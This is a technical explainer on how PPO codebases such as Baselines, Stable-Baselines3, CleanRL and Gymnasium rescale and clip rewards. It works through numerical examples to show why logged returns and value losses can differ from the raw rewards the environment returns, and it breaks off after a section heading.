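# Reward normalisation and clipping in PPO implementations: how the logged and optimised rewards come to differ from the environment's

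## How PPO uses a reward

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error, with a numerical reward as feedback. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It has since become a common default for robot control. Developers of language models also use it to train models with scores that stand in for human preferences (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

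PPO as published uses rewards exactly as the environment returns them. Much of the PPO code in use rescales the rewards, clips large ones, and alters two other quantities that depend on them. A training log can therefore contain numbers that the environment never produced.

### The basic terms

At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action might be the motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step minus a penalty for energy use. The raw reward is r_t as the environment returns it, before any code changes it. In language-model training, an action is a token (a word or part of one), and the raw reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score text.

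The agent chooses actions using the policy π_θ(a | s), a neural network that gives the probability of each action a in state s. Training changes the network's parameters θ.

An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. It terminates when it reaches a state that the task defines as final, for instance because the robot fell over. It is truncated when something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops it. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface to such environments, explains why code has to distinguish the two. After a termination there is no more reward to come, so the value of the future is zero. After a truncation the robot could have walked on and earned more, so the code should add an estimate of that future reward. Before version 0.26 the interface returned a single flag, `done`, for both cases, and a lot of older code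 still treats every ending as a termination.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity of interest from step t onwards is

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With the usual γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead gets about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and rewards much further ahead than 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps hardly count. The size of the discounted sum also depends on γ. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 at γ = 0.99 but only 10 at γ = 0.9. This affects reward scaling, which uses a discounted sum to set the scale.

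The value function V(s), or critic, is a network that predicts this discounted sum from state s under the current policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. Formally, it is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. A total of 50 points may be excellent from a bad position but poor from a good one. PPO learns from advantages because subtracting the critic's prediction removes much of that noise.

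### From rewards to advantages

Nobody knows the true advantage, so the code has to estimate it. PPO implementations generally use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking robots. It starts from the one-step surprise, or temporal-difference residual:

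δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

With a perfect critic, δ_t would equal the advantage on average. Real critics make errors, and δ_t inherits them. The alternative is to add up actual rewards over many steps before falling back on the critic, which reduces the dependence on its errors but brings in the randomness of everything that happened along the way. GAE takes a weighted average over all these look-ahead lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. The algebra collapses to a short formula:

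Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The estimate is the one-step surprise δ_t when λ = 0, and the full discounted sum of actual rewards minus V(s_t) when λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 in their 2017 experiments. Code computes the sum backwards from the last step, as Â_t = δ_t + γλ Â_{t+1}, and sets both V(s_{t+1}) and Â_{t+1} to zero after a termination.

The example is a three-step episode that ends in termination, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so γλ = 0.9405. The rewards are 1, 0 and 5, and the critic's predictions are 4, 4 and 3. The table reads from the bottom row up.

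| t | r_t | V(s_t) | δ_t | Â_t | Value target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 0.99 × 4 − 4 = 0.96 | 0.96 + 0.9405 × 0.851 = 1.760 | 5.760 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.99 × 3 − 4 = −1.03 | −1.03 + 0.9405 × 2 = 0.851 | 4.851 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 | 2 | 5 |

The middle action received no reward and has a negative δ, but its advantage is positive because a large reward followed. The last column shows the value target, Â_t + V(s_t). The critic trains on the squared difference between its prediction and this target.

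Suppose instead that a time limit had cut the episode off after the third step, and that the critic's value estimate for the next state is 3. The last δ becomes 5 + 0.99 × 3 − 3 = 4.97, and the advantage of the first action rises from 1.76 to 4.39. OpenAI's PPO code handles this case incorrectly. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track), a line-by-line reconstruction of that code, reports that the code omits the next state's value estimate after a truncation, as it does after a termination. The reconstruction keeps this error to reproduce the original results.

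Rewards enter these calculations only through δ_t, which also contains the critic's predictions. Halving every reward and every prediction halves the advantages. If only the rewards are halved, and the critic still predicts on the old scale, the three advantages in the example become −0.95, −1.50 and −0.50. Every action now looks worse than expected, although the agent behaved the same way. Further training would adjust the critic to the new scale, but until then the mismatch distorts the advantages the policy learns from.

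### The clipped objective

PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. In the main robot benchmark of 2017 a batch held 2,048 steps, and the code went through it ten times in minibatches of 64. During those passes the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, π_old. The probability ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

measures how far it has moved for each recorded action. (The 2017 paper writes r_t for this ratio, the same symbol that it uses for the reward.) PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

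min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. OpenAI gave 0.1 or 0.2 as the usual ε.

The first action in the table has an advantage of 1.76. With ε = 0.2 and a ratio of 1.1, the expression equals 1.94, and making the action more probable would raise it. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 2.64 and the clipped term is 2.11. The minimum is 2.11, which no longer changes with θ, so this sample contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 0.5, the minimum is the unclipped term, 0.88, and the sample's gradient still raises the action's probability. For an action with a negative advantage, the gradient lowers the probability while the ratio is above 0.8 and is zero once the ratio falls below that.

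Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it does not prevent the policy from doing so, as Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tracked the largest ratios while PPO trained a simulated humanoid and found them consistently above 1 + ε. Every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient step on a batch is the same as it would be without clipping, and its size depends on the optimiser. Clipping still improves performance. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

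This ε is separate from the limits on rewards and values. It applies to a ratio of two probabilities, which has no units and does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The reward limit, usually ±10, applies to a single step's reward after scaling. Value clipping, as implemented in OpenAI's code, restricts how far the critic's prediction can move from its old value, in units of discounted reward. These limits are easy to confuse because, as Engstrom and colleagues note, that code uses the same number for the value limit as for the ratio. A setting of 0.2 therefore means a 20 per cent change in probability for the ratio, but a change of 0.2 units of predicted reward for the value.

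### Where code changes the reward signal

Code may step in at four points between the environment and the update of the networks:

1. Reward scaling divides the raw reward by σ_t, the running standard deviation of the discounted reward sum, and the result is the scaled reward.
2. Reward clipping replaces a scaled reward beyond a fixed limit, usually ±10, with the limit itself, and the result is the clipped reward.
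3. Value clipping limits the critic's training signal, once GAE has turned the clipped rewards into advantages and value targets.
4. Advantage normalisation subtracts the mean of a batch of advantages and divides by their standard deviation before they enter the clipped objective.

With σ_t = 2, for example, scaling turns a raw reward of 30 into 15, clipping reduces that to 10, and GAE uses the 10. Both steps happen while the agent collects data, in a wrapper, which is code around the environment that changes what passes in or out. Value clipping and advantage normalisation happen later, during training. Their order in the code makes no difference, because the value targets go to the critic and the advantages go to the policy, and some codebases normalise the advantages first.

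A run need not use all four. The ICLR Blog Track checklist lists value clipping and advantage normalisation among the core details for every task, but reward scaling and the ±10 clip only for tasks with continuous actions, such as simulated robots. For Atari games, OpenAI's code has a cruder wrapper that keeps only the sign of the reward (+1, 0 or −1).

### How the steps spread, and why people call them hidden

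The four steps became common largely through Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement-learning code. ICLR Blog Track traces its history through the recorded changes. The first PPO code in Baselines, called `pposgd`, dates from 20 July 2017. On 16 November 2017 the maintainers added a rewrite, `ppo2`, and renamed the older version `ppo1`. OpenAI presented `ppo2` as a GPU version that ran about three times as fast on Atari, and mentioned no change to the algorithm. Revisions continued until the last merge on 31 January 2020, and some of them changed benchmark scores.

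That last version of `ppo2` is the one that others copied. Stable Baselines began as a fork of the whole repository. Its successor Stable-Baselines3, the single-file library CleanRL and the repository `pytorch-a2c-ppo-acktr-gail` all follow `ppo2` closely. They also borrowed from each other, and the header of Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* credits both Stable Baselines and `pytorch-a2c-ppo-acktr-gail`.

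Libraries based on `ppo2` do not always have the same defaults. Stable Baselines applies value clipping unless the user passes a negative number, whereas Stable-Baselines3 leaves it off unless the user sets a limit. Knowing which library a run used, or that the library follows `ppo2`, is therefore not enough to tell which steps the run applied.

Researchers still adopt these steps as a package. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses value clipping and per-minibatch advantage normalisation, citing the 37-details checklist for both. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes advantage normalisation as a feature of many PPO implementations, but argues for removing it.

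The 2017 paper presents a simpler algorithm, in which the critic trains on a plain squared error, rewards enter GAE unchanged, and advantages go straight into the clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine additions in the Baselines code that were "not (or only barely) described" in the paper, including reward scaling, reward clipping and value clipping, and called them code-level optimizations. In the notes to Stable Baselines' *PPO2*, the maintainers warn of modifications "not documented by OpenAI" and name value clipping and advantage normalisation. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO* repeats the warning.

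Neither note mentions the rewards. Value clipping and advantage normalisation are in `ppo2`'s own training code, but reward scaling and reward clipping are in a separate file, in a wrapper called `VecNormalize`. Someone could therefore read all of the PPO code without learning that the rewards had been changed before they reached it.

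## Finding where a codebase changes the reward and which number it logs

A reward may pass through several pieces of code between the environment and the loss, and the logging code can read it at any point along the way. Two runs with identical training can therefore log different returns. Tracing a single reward through the code shows which number a log contains.

### Tracing one reward

The trace has three steps:

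1. List the wrappers from the inside out, starting at the environment. The innermost wrapper handles the reward first.
2. Among them, find the recorder, the wrapper that adds up the rewards of each episode for the log. Wrappers inside the recorder change the reward before it gets there. Wrappers outside it have no effect on the logged return.
3. Find the line that puts the reward into the rollout buffer, which holds a batch of experience until training. Follow the reward from there into the advantages, the value targets and the loss.

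CleanRL's *ppo_continuous_action.py* is a good place to practise, because the whole trace fits in one file of 332 lines. Its function `make_env` creates the environment and then wraps it line by line, so reading from top to bottom gives the order from the inside out. Three of the wrappers deal with rewards. `RecordEpisodeStatistics` is the recorder, `NormalizeReward` divides by σ_t, and `TransformReward` clips the result to ±10. Suppose the environment returns a raw reward of 30 when σ_t = 2:

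| Point in the code | Reward | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the environment | 30 | The recorder adds it to the episode's return, which the log shows as `episodic_return` |
| After `NormalizeReward` | 15 | To the next wrapper only |
| After `TransformReward` | 10 | The main loop stores it in the rollout buffer |
| Rollout buffer | 10 | GAE uses it for the advantages and value targets |

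The log counts 30 for this step, and PPO learns from 10. The 15 appears in neither place.

Other curves in the same log are computed from the scaled and clipped rewards. CleanRL computes `losses/value_loss` from the value targets, which are in scaled units. If the critic's prediction is off by 6 raw points and σ_t = 2, the error in the loss is 3, and its square is 9 instead of 36. The value loss therefore cannot be compared with the returns plotted beside it, or with the value loss of a run without reward scaling. The log also contains the explained variance, which measures how well the critic's predictions match the targets. It is a ratio, so the scale cancels out, but the targets still contain clipped rewards.

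CleanRL's documentation page *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* describes the value loss as the mean across all data points, but the script logs only the loss of the last minibatch, which by default holds 64 of the batch's 2,048 steps. Stable-Baselines3 logs the average over every minibatch in every pass, so its curve should be smoother even if training is identical.

Printing a Gymnasium environment shows the names of its wrappers, outermost first, but the names don't always identify how the reward is changed. According to Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, `TransformReward` applies whatever function the user supplies, so a printout of CleanRL's chain would show that name but not the ±10 limit. To find the limit, one has to read the line that creates the wrapper.

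A vectorised environment combines parallel copies of the environment so that the agent can step them together, and there may be wrappers inside it, outside it, or both. CleanRL wraps each copy separately, so each has its own σ_t. With more than one copy (the default is one), a raw reward of 30 could enter the buffer as 10 (clipped from 15) from a copy with σ_t = 2 and as 7.5 from a copy with σ_t = 4. Stable-Baselines3's `VecNormalize` wraps the whole vectorised environment and keeps a single σ_t for all copies.

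A list of wrappers can also miss a change. skrl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documents a `rewards_shaper` function that is set in the agent's configuration, without a wrapper. Tianshou, another reinforcement-learning library, has a `reward_normalization` setting, but its documentation describes it as normalising the estimated values. The CleanRL script `ppo_continuous_action_envpool_xla_jax_scan.py`, whose training process is similar to Tianshou's, takes a similar approach. It runs GAE on the raw rollout rewards and then normalises the resulting returns, so the reward of 30 would still be 30 when GAE used it.

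Code comments also need checking. The comment for `clip_reward` in Stable-Baselines3 describes it as the maximum absolute value for the "discounted reward", but the code clips the scaled reward of a single step.

### Wrapper order and the logged return

Take an episode with raw rewards of 2, 4 and 30, and hold σ_t at 2 for simplicity. The logged return depends on where the recorder sits:

| Position of the recorder | Rewards it adds up | Logged return |
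|---|---|---|
| Inside the normaliser | 2, 4, 30 | 36 |
| Between the normaliser and the clip | 1, 2, 15 | 18 |
| Outside both | 1, 2, 10 | 13 |

The recorder passes rewards on unchanged, so moving it does not affect training. In CleanRL, moving one line of `make_env` would change the logged return from the first to the third.

An outside recorder also logs returns in a unit that changes during the run. Suppose an agent's raw return improves from 1,000 to 3,000 while σ_t grows from 2 to 10. Even if no reward reaches the clip limit, the logged return falls from about 500 to about 300. Someone who read the curve as the environment's score would conclude that the agent had got worse.

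Stable-Baselines3 usually records returns with `Monitor`, a wrapper around each individual environment that the helper function `make_vec_env` adds automatically. `VecNormalize` wraps the vectorised environment, outside `Monitor`, so the logged `ep_rew_mean` is an average of raw returns, by default over the last 100 episodes. The library also has a recorder for vectorised environments, `VecMonitor`. If a user places it outside `VecNormalize`, it records scaled and clipped returns, which overwrite the figures from any `Monitor` further in. The library prints a warning about the overwriting. Neither position would log a return of 18 for the example, because `VecNormalize` scales and clips in a single line of code, so a recorder can't be placed between the two steps.

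MO-Gymnasium is a relative of Gymnasium for tasks with several objectives, so its environments return a list of rewards at each step, for instance one for speed and one for energy use. Its *Vector Wrappers* explicitly warns users to vectorise the environment before adding the recorder. The developers added this warning in version 1.0.1, in August 2023, according to its *Release Notes*. The warning appears next to a description of the recorder's output format and does not mention normalisation.

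Following the warning can still change which return the log contains. The normaliser and the clipper in MO-Gymnasium's *Wrappers* each wrap a single environment. If a user applies them, then vectorises, then adds the recorder as instructed, the recorder sits outside both and logs the rewards they have changed. Each wrapper changes only one reward in the list, so the log may show the speed return in scaled units and the energy return in raw ones.

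Recorders can also have bugs. MO-Gymnasium's recorder also logs a discounted return, and version 1.2.0 (October 2024) fixed an off-by-one error in it. The changelog in skrl's *Installation* lists a fix in version 2.1.0 (May 2026) to how the library indexed finished episodes when tracking cumulative rewards. A simple test for both problems is to run a dummy environment that gives a reward of 30 at each of three steps and then terminates. If the log shows anything other than 90, either a wrapper has changed the rewards before they reach the recorder or the recorder is wrong.

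### Evaluation with saved statistics

An evaluation runs the trained policy without further learning, often in a new copy of the environment. `VecNormalize` keeps separate running statistics for normalising observations and rewards. The policy takes observations as input, so it needs the same observation scaling as in training, and wrong observation statistics change what the agent does. Wrong reward statistics change only the score, because the policy does not take the reward as input.

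Setting the wrapper's `training` to False freezes both sets of statistics. A separate setting, `norm_reward`, must be False for the wrapper to return raw rewards. It is easy to change the first and forget the second, in which case a raw reward of 30 still comes out as 10, and an evaluation loop that adds up the rewards it receives will report a scaled and clipped score. The library's `evaluate_policy` avoids this when the environment has a `Monitor`, because it takes the episode returns from the `Monitor`.

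The opposite mistake is to leave `training` on, so that each evaluation step updates the statistics even with `norm_reward` off. If the evaluation uses a separate copy of the environment, its observation scaling drifts during evaluation. If it shares its wrapper with training, the evaluation episodes also alter σ_t, which changes the rewards in later training.

The normalisation statistics are stored in the `VecNormalize` wrapper, which has its own `save` and `load` functions, so saving the model does not save them. A new wrapper starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it keeps those values if `training` is off. A policy trained on normalised observations then receives nearly unscaled ones and may perform badly even though nothing is wrong with the network. In a GitHub discussion reposted in Lightrun's *Some questions regarding VecNormalize*, a maintainer tells a user that they forgot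 to save and load the wrapper.

Loading the wrapper restores its settings as well as its statistics. If the user saved it during training, `training` and `norm_reward` are normally both on, and the user has to switch them off before evaluating. The saved file does not include the discounted reward sums of the episodes in progress, so these restart at zero. This matters little because the file includes the variance built up from earlier sums.

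Resuming training without restoring the normalisation statistics makes the advantages wrong until σ_t settles, because the critic still predicts on the old scale. If σ_t had reached 2, a raw reward of 4 entered the buffer as 2 before the restart. A new wrapper gives its starting variance almost no weight and updates σ_t before scaling the reward, so the first few steps set the scale. With a single environment, a first reward of 4 makes σ_t about 0.04. The scaled reward is then close to 100, which the wrapper clips to 10.

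### Recovering raw rewards

In Stable-Baselines3, `get_original_reward` returns a copy of the reward that `VecNormalize` stored before normalising it, which is 30 in the running example. It returns only the most recent step's reward, so a user who wants the raw rewards for a whole run has to call it after every step and save the results. The "original" reward is the one that reached `VecNormalize`, which may already differ from the environment's. If an inner wrapper had reduced the 30 to its sign, as the Atari wrapper does, the function would return 1.

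`unnormalize_reward` multiplies the processed reward by σ_t. This recovers the raw reward exactly if the reward was inside the clipping limits and σ_t has not changed. With σ_t = 2, a raw reward of 8 becomes 4 and then 8 again. The reward of 30 was clipped to 10, so the function returns 20.

No formula can recover the exact raw reward from a clipped value in the buffer. For a positive raw reward r, scaling and clipping give min(r/σ_t, 10), and multiplying by σ_t gives min(r, 10σ_t). With σ_t = 2, raw rewards of 20, 30 and 2,000 are all stored as 10, and multiplying by σ_t turns all three into 20. With this σ_t, a stored 10 means only that the raw reward was at least 20.

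Recovering an old reward also requires the σ_t from its own step, but the function uses the current one. If σ_t has risen from 2 to 2.5 since the wrapper processed the reward of 8, the stored 4 comes back as 10. The function also returns its input unchanged when `norm_reward` is off, so someone who loads a wrapper, turns `norm_reward` off for an evaluation and then passes in stored training rewards gets the scaled numbers back with no error message. It is therefore safer to log raw rewards during training if they may be needed later.

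### Default settings in six codebases

Before tracing a run, a reader can guess what it did from the codebase's defaults. For OpenAI's Baselines, CleanRL's documentation points to `common/vec_env/vec_normalize.py` for the reward steps and `ppo2/model.py` for the other two. The table also covers RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library in the distributed computing framework Ray.

| | Baselines `ppo2` | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL, continuous actions | Ray RLlib | Tianshou, before 2.0 | skrl, before 2.0 |
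|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | On for continuous actions | Off unless the user adds `VecNormalize` | On | None in the PPO settings | Off | Off |
| Reward limit | ±10 with scaling | ±10 with `VecNormalize` | ±10 | None in the PPO settings | None in the PPO settings | None in the PPO settings |
| Value clipping | On, same limit as the ratio | Off | On, 0.2 | On, 10, under a different rule | Off | Off |
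| Advantage normalisation | On, per minibatch | On, per minibatch | On, per minibatch | On, whole batch (older interface) | On, per minibatch | On, whole batch |

Advantage normalisation is the only step that all six share, though some apply it to each minibatch and others to the whole batch. A Stable-Baselines3 run with default settings and no `VecNormalize` trains on raw rewards, whereas CleanRL's script for continuous actions scales and clips them unless someone edits the file. The CleanRL script has command-line switches for value clipping and advantage normalisation but none for the two reward wrappers, so the settings it logs with each run don't include reward scaling or the ±10 limit.

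The CleanRL column applies only to that script. The library's basic `ppo.py` has no reward scaling, and its Atari script keeps only the sign of the reward.

RLlib's value-clipping limit of 10 can't be compared directly with the 0.2 used elsewhere, because RLlib limits the critic's loss and the others limit how far its prediction moves. RLlib's older interface warns the user when the mean reward in a batch is above its limit. The message describes this number as the mean reward "returned from the environment", but the code reads it from the training batch, after any wrapper has changed it. Large negative means, such as −50, trigger no warning, although the critic has to predict values as large in magnitude as it would for positive ones.

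In skrl, the version matters most for value clipping. Before version 2.0.0 (April 2026), the default configuration set the limit `value_clip` to 0.2 but turned clipping off with a separate switch, `clip_predicted_values`. Version 2.0.0 removed the switch and clips values whenever `value_clip` is above zero. A user who moves an old configuration to the new version, keeps the 0.2 and deletes the obsolete switch therefore turns on value clipping, perhaps unintentionally.

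## Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation

Reward scaling is the first change to the reward in codebases that use all four steps. One task may give a reward of 1 for a success and another 1,000, and scaling brings both to a similar size so that the same learning rate can work for each. The wrapper has no prior information about the task, so it estimates the scale from the rewards as they arrive.

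### The calculation

At each step the wrapper receives a raw reward r_t and does three things:

1. It updates the discounted reward sum, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t.
2. It adds R_t to the running mean and variance.
3. It returns r_t / √(var + ε).

The square root is σ_t. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε that limits PPO's ratio.

The wrapper doesn't store the old sums. It keeps only their count n, mean μ and variance v, and merges each new batch of sums into them. For a batch of m sums with mean μ_b and variance v_b, the update is

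d = μ_b − μ

μ_new = μ + d · m / (n + m)

v_new = ( n·v + m·v_b + d² · n·m / (n + m) ) / (n + m)

n_new = n + m

The first two terms in the variance formula average the old and new variances, weighted by count. The third adds the spread due to the difference between the two means. With a single environment, m = 1 and v_b = 0. Stable-Baselines3's `VecNormalize` merges one sum from each parallel environment, so eight environments give m = 8.

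The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the full formula in an older file, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.normalize*. The count starts at 0.0001, so the first real data almost completely replace the starting variance of 1.

Suppose that after 999 steps the sums have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. The last sum was 10 and the next raw reward is 10.1. With γ = 0.99, the new sum is 0.99 × 10 + 10.1 = 20, so d = 10. The new variance is (999 × 4 + 100 × 999/1,000) / 1,000 = 4.096, which gives σ_t = 2.024. The wrapper divides the reward by this σ_t, which the reward itself has raised, and returns 10.1 / 2.024 = 4.99.

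### Why the scale comes from a discounted sum

In August 2018 a Baselines user asked why the code didn't divide rewards by their own standard deviation, in a GitHub exchange that Lightrun reposted as *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates*. A contributor, unixpickle, replied that neural networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, learn badly from very large or very small targets. The critic's targets are discounted sums of rewards (returns), so the returns need to be a reasonable size.

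Two reward sequences from the reply show how far rewards and returns can differ. In the first, the rewards are 100, −101, 102, −99 and so on. They nearly cancel, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum eventually alternates between roughly 50 and −50. In the second, every reward is only 10, but the return is about 1,000.

Suppose each reward in the second sequence is either 9 or 11 at random, in episodes of 200 steps that end in termination. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by it would change nothing, and the critic would still have to predict about 866 at the start of each episode. The discounted sum climbs from about 10 to about 866 during an episode, with a standard deviation of about 241. Dividing the rewards by 241 instead reduces the critic's first target to about 3.6, which is much easier for a network to learn.

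The true return from step t depends on future rewards, which the wrapper hasn't seen yet. R_t uses past rewards instead:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t−1} + γ² r_{t−2} + …

This approximation works if the rewards have similar statistics when read backwards. In an unbroken stream whose statistics don't change over time, the two sums have exactly the same variance, because the correlation between rewards k steps apart is the same in both directions. The approximation can be inaccurate when episodes end or the policy changes.

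In PPO, rewards are scaled to control the size of the critic's targets and the advantages, and the standard deviation of the discounted sum is a better divisor for this than that of the rewards themselves. However, according to a comment in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_reward*, the current wrapper for a single environment, using the discounted sum "makes no sense" and remains only for backward compatibility. The comment would be right if the purpose were to give the rewards themselves unit variance, as the wrapper's name, `NormalizeReward`, suggests.

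### Why the code does not subtract the mean

Standardising a set of numbers usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The reward wrapper divides without subtracting a mean. It tracks the mean of the sums only to compute their variance.

Subtraction could change which behaviour is best. Imagine a simulated robot that can walk carefully, earning 1 per step for 200 steps before it falls, or run, earning 3 per step but falling after 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are:

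| Treatment of the rewards | Walking, 200 steps | Running, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 86.6 | 28.7 |
| Divided by 2 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 subtracted from each | −86.6 | 9.6 |

Division preserves the ranking. Subtracting 2, however, changes the reward for each careful step from 1 to −1, so the robot does better by running and falling early. Because the constant is subtracted at every step the robot stays upright, it penalises long episodes.

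In the Baselines exchange, unixpickle gave a simpler case. If every reward is 1, the agent benefits from staying alive, but subtracting the mean makes every reward 0 and removes that incentive. The documentation of lagom, another reinforcement-learning library, gives a similar reason for keeping the mean, saying that subtracting it would alter the shape of the reward and might hurt performance.

The problem arises only if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant c lowers every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), which is 200 for c = 2 and γ = 0.99, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the wrapper may also be used on tasks that do end.

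### Scaled rewards do not have unit variance

Gymnasium's documentation now warns that `NormalizeReward` does not give rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, though its name leads many people to expect this. In the documentation's example, which uses random actions in `MountainCarContinuous-v0`, the variance of the rewards over one episode is 0.00089 without the wrapper and 0.0102 with it. The standard deviation therefore rises from 0.03 to 0.10, still far below 1.

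How much the scaled rewards vary depends on how successive rewards relate to each other. For a long stream of rewards without episode ends, γ = 0.99 gives:

| Pattern of the raw rewards | Formula | Variance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only very slowly, over far more than 100 steps | (1 − γ)² | 0.0001 |
| Independent from step to step | 1 − γ² | 0.0199 |
| Alternates between a positive and an equal negative value | (1 + γ)² | 3.96 |

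Slowly changing rewards accumulate in the discounted sum, so σ_t is large and the scaled rewards vary little. Their standard deviation may be 0.01 even when the wrapper is working correctly. Alternating rewards cancel in the sum, which leaves σ_t smaller than the rewards themselves.

The same Gymnasium page still contains two statements that don't match the code. One is that the discounted returns will have a mean of 0, which can't be true in general because the wrapper doesn't subtract anything. The other is a comment in the MountainCar example that the variance of the rewards "will approach 0.99 with more episodes". In that task, each step's reward is a small penalty for the engine's force, and the random actions are independent, so the variance should approach 0.0199 as long as the car doesn't reach the goal. The measured 0.0102 comes from a single episode with a new wrapper, while σ_t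 was still settling.

The page also gives (1 − γ)² as the variance of an "exponential moving average". This average is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ, so if the sum has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 − γ)². The variance of a single reward can be different.

### What happens at the end of an episode

The formula R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t does not specify what to do when one episode ends and another begins. Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium handle this differently.

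When an episode ends, Stable-Baselines3 adds the last reward to the sum, updates the statistics, and then sets the sum to zero. It resets the sum whenever the `dones` flag is true, and its guide to vectorised environments explains that this flag covers time limits as well as terminations.

Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper uses R_t = γR_{t−1}(1 − terminated) + r_t, where `terminated` is 1 on a terminating step and 0 otherwise. This drops the old sum one step earlier, on the terminating step itself, but keeps the final reward, which carries over into the next episode. After a truncation, the whole sum carries over because `terminated` is 0.

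Suppose that the sum is 3 before the last step, the last reward is 1 and the next episode starts with a reward of 0:

| | Stable-Baselines3 | Gymnasium, single environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sum on the last step, termination | 3.97 | 1 |
| Sum on the next step | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sum on the last step, truncation | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Sum on the next step | 0 | 3.93 |

This can make a large difference to σ_t if the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every episode terminates after 200 steps, with a reward of 1 on the last step in half of the episodes and no other reward.

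In Stable-Baselines3 the sum is 1 on the last step of a successful episode and 0 on every other step. One step in 400 has a sum of 1, so the long-run standard deviation is

σ = √(1/400 × 399/400) = 0.050

and a success becomes 1/0.050 = 20.0.

In Gymnasium the sum is also 1 on the last step of a successful episode, but it then fades through the next episode as 0.99, 0.99² and so on down to 0.99¹⁹⁹, until the next termination removes it. After a failure it is 0 for 200 steps. The average of all these sums is 0.2165 and the average of their squares is 0.1234, so

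σ = √(0.1234 − 0.2165²) = 0.277

and a success becomes 3.6. Both figures are before any clipping, and a limit of ±10 would cut the 20.0 in half.

In this example, Gymnasium's rule gives exactly the standard deviation of the true returns, even though it carries a reward into the next episode, where that reward has no bearing. The true return in a successful episode is 1 on the last step, 0.99 on the step before it and 0.99¹⁹⁹ on the first step. Gymnasium's R_t takes the same 200 values in reverse order, so both have a standard deviation of 0.277. Stable-Baselines3 misses these values because R_t includes only current and past rewards, and no steps follow the reward within its own episode.

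A short script by maitchison (2022) compares both rules with the true return. In one test, each step has a 1 per cent chance of ending the episode, and only these final steps give a reward, which ranges from 1 to 4. Over a long run with γ = 0.99, the true returns have a standard deviation of 0.97. Carrying the final reward over also gives 0.97, whereas setting the sum to zero afterwards gives 0.27. The other test has only six steps, with γ = 0.9 and a reward in the middle of the second episode. The true figure there is 0.66, and setting the sum to zero comes closer (0.86) than carrying the reward over (1.11). Six steps are too few to favour either rule in general, but the test shows that carrying over isn't always more accurate.

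Time limits can make Gymnasium's scaled reward grow even when neither the task nor the agent changes. If an agent earns 10 on every step and each episode stops at a 200-step limit, Stable-Baselines3 resets the sum after each episode and gets σ = 241, for a scaled reward of 0.041. Gymnasium never resets the sum in this case, so it climbs to 1,000 during the first few hundred steps and stays there. Because the sum is then constant, σ_t falls as the initial climb makes up less of the data, to about 70 after 10,000 steps and 7 after a million. Over that period the scaled reward grows from 0.14 to 1.4, which is 34 times the Stable-Baselines3 value.

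Real rewards vary, so σ_t would level off at the spread that variation produces. The effect should be strongest for a robot that collects a steady bonus for staying upright and nearly always reaches the time limit.

In an open Stable-Baselines3 issue, *Assert that the VecNormalize wrapper handles the new truncations correctly* (2022), a maintainer guesses that how truncations are handled "should not matter much", because scaling is meant to avoid large values and to change along with the agent's performance, but adds that someone should check. The guess is plausible for rewards that vary around zero, since neither rule then builds up a large sum. It doesn't hold for the steady bonus, and at terminations the choice of rule changes the value of a success more than fivefold in the 200-step example. Advantage normalisation may cancel much of this difference in the policy update, but the critic's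 targets still differ in size.

### Gymnasium's corrections

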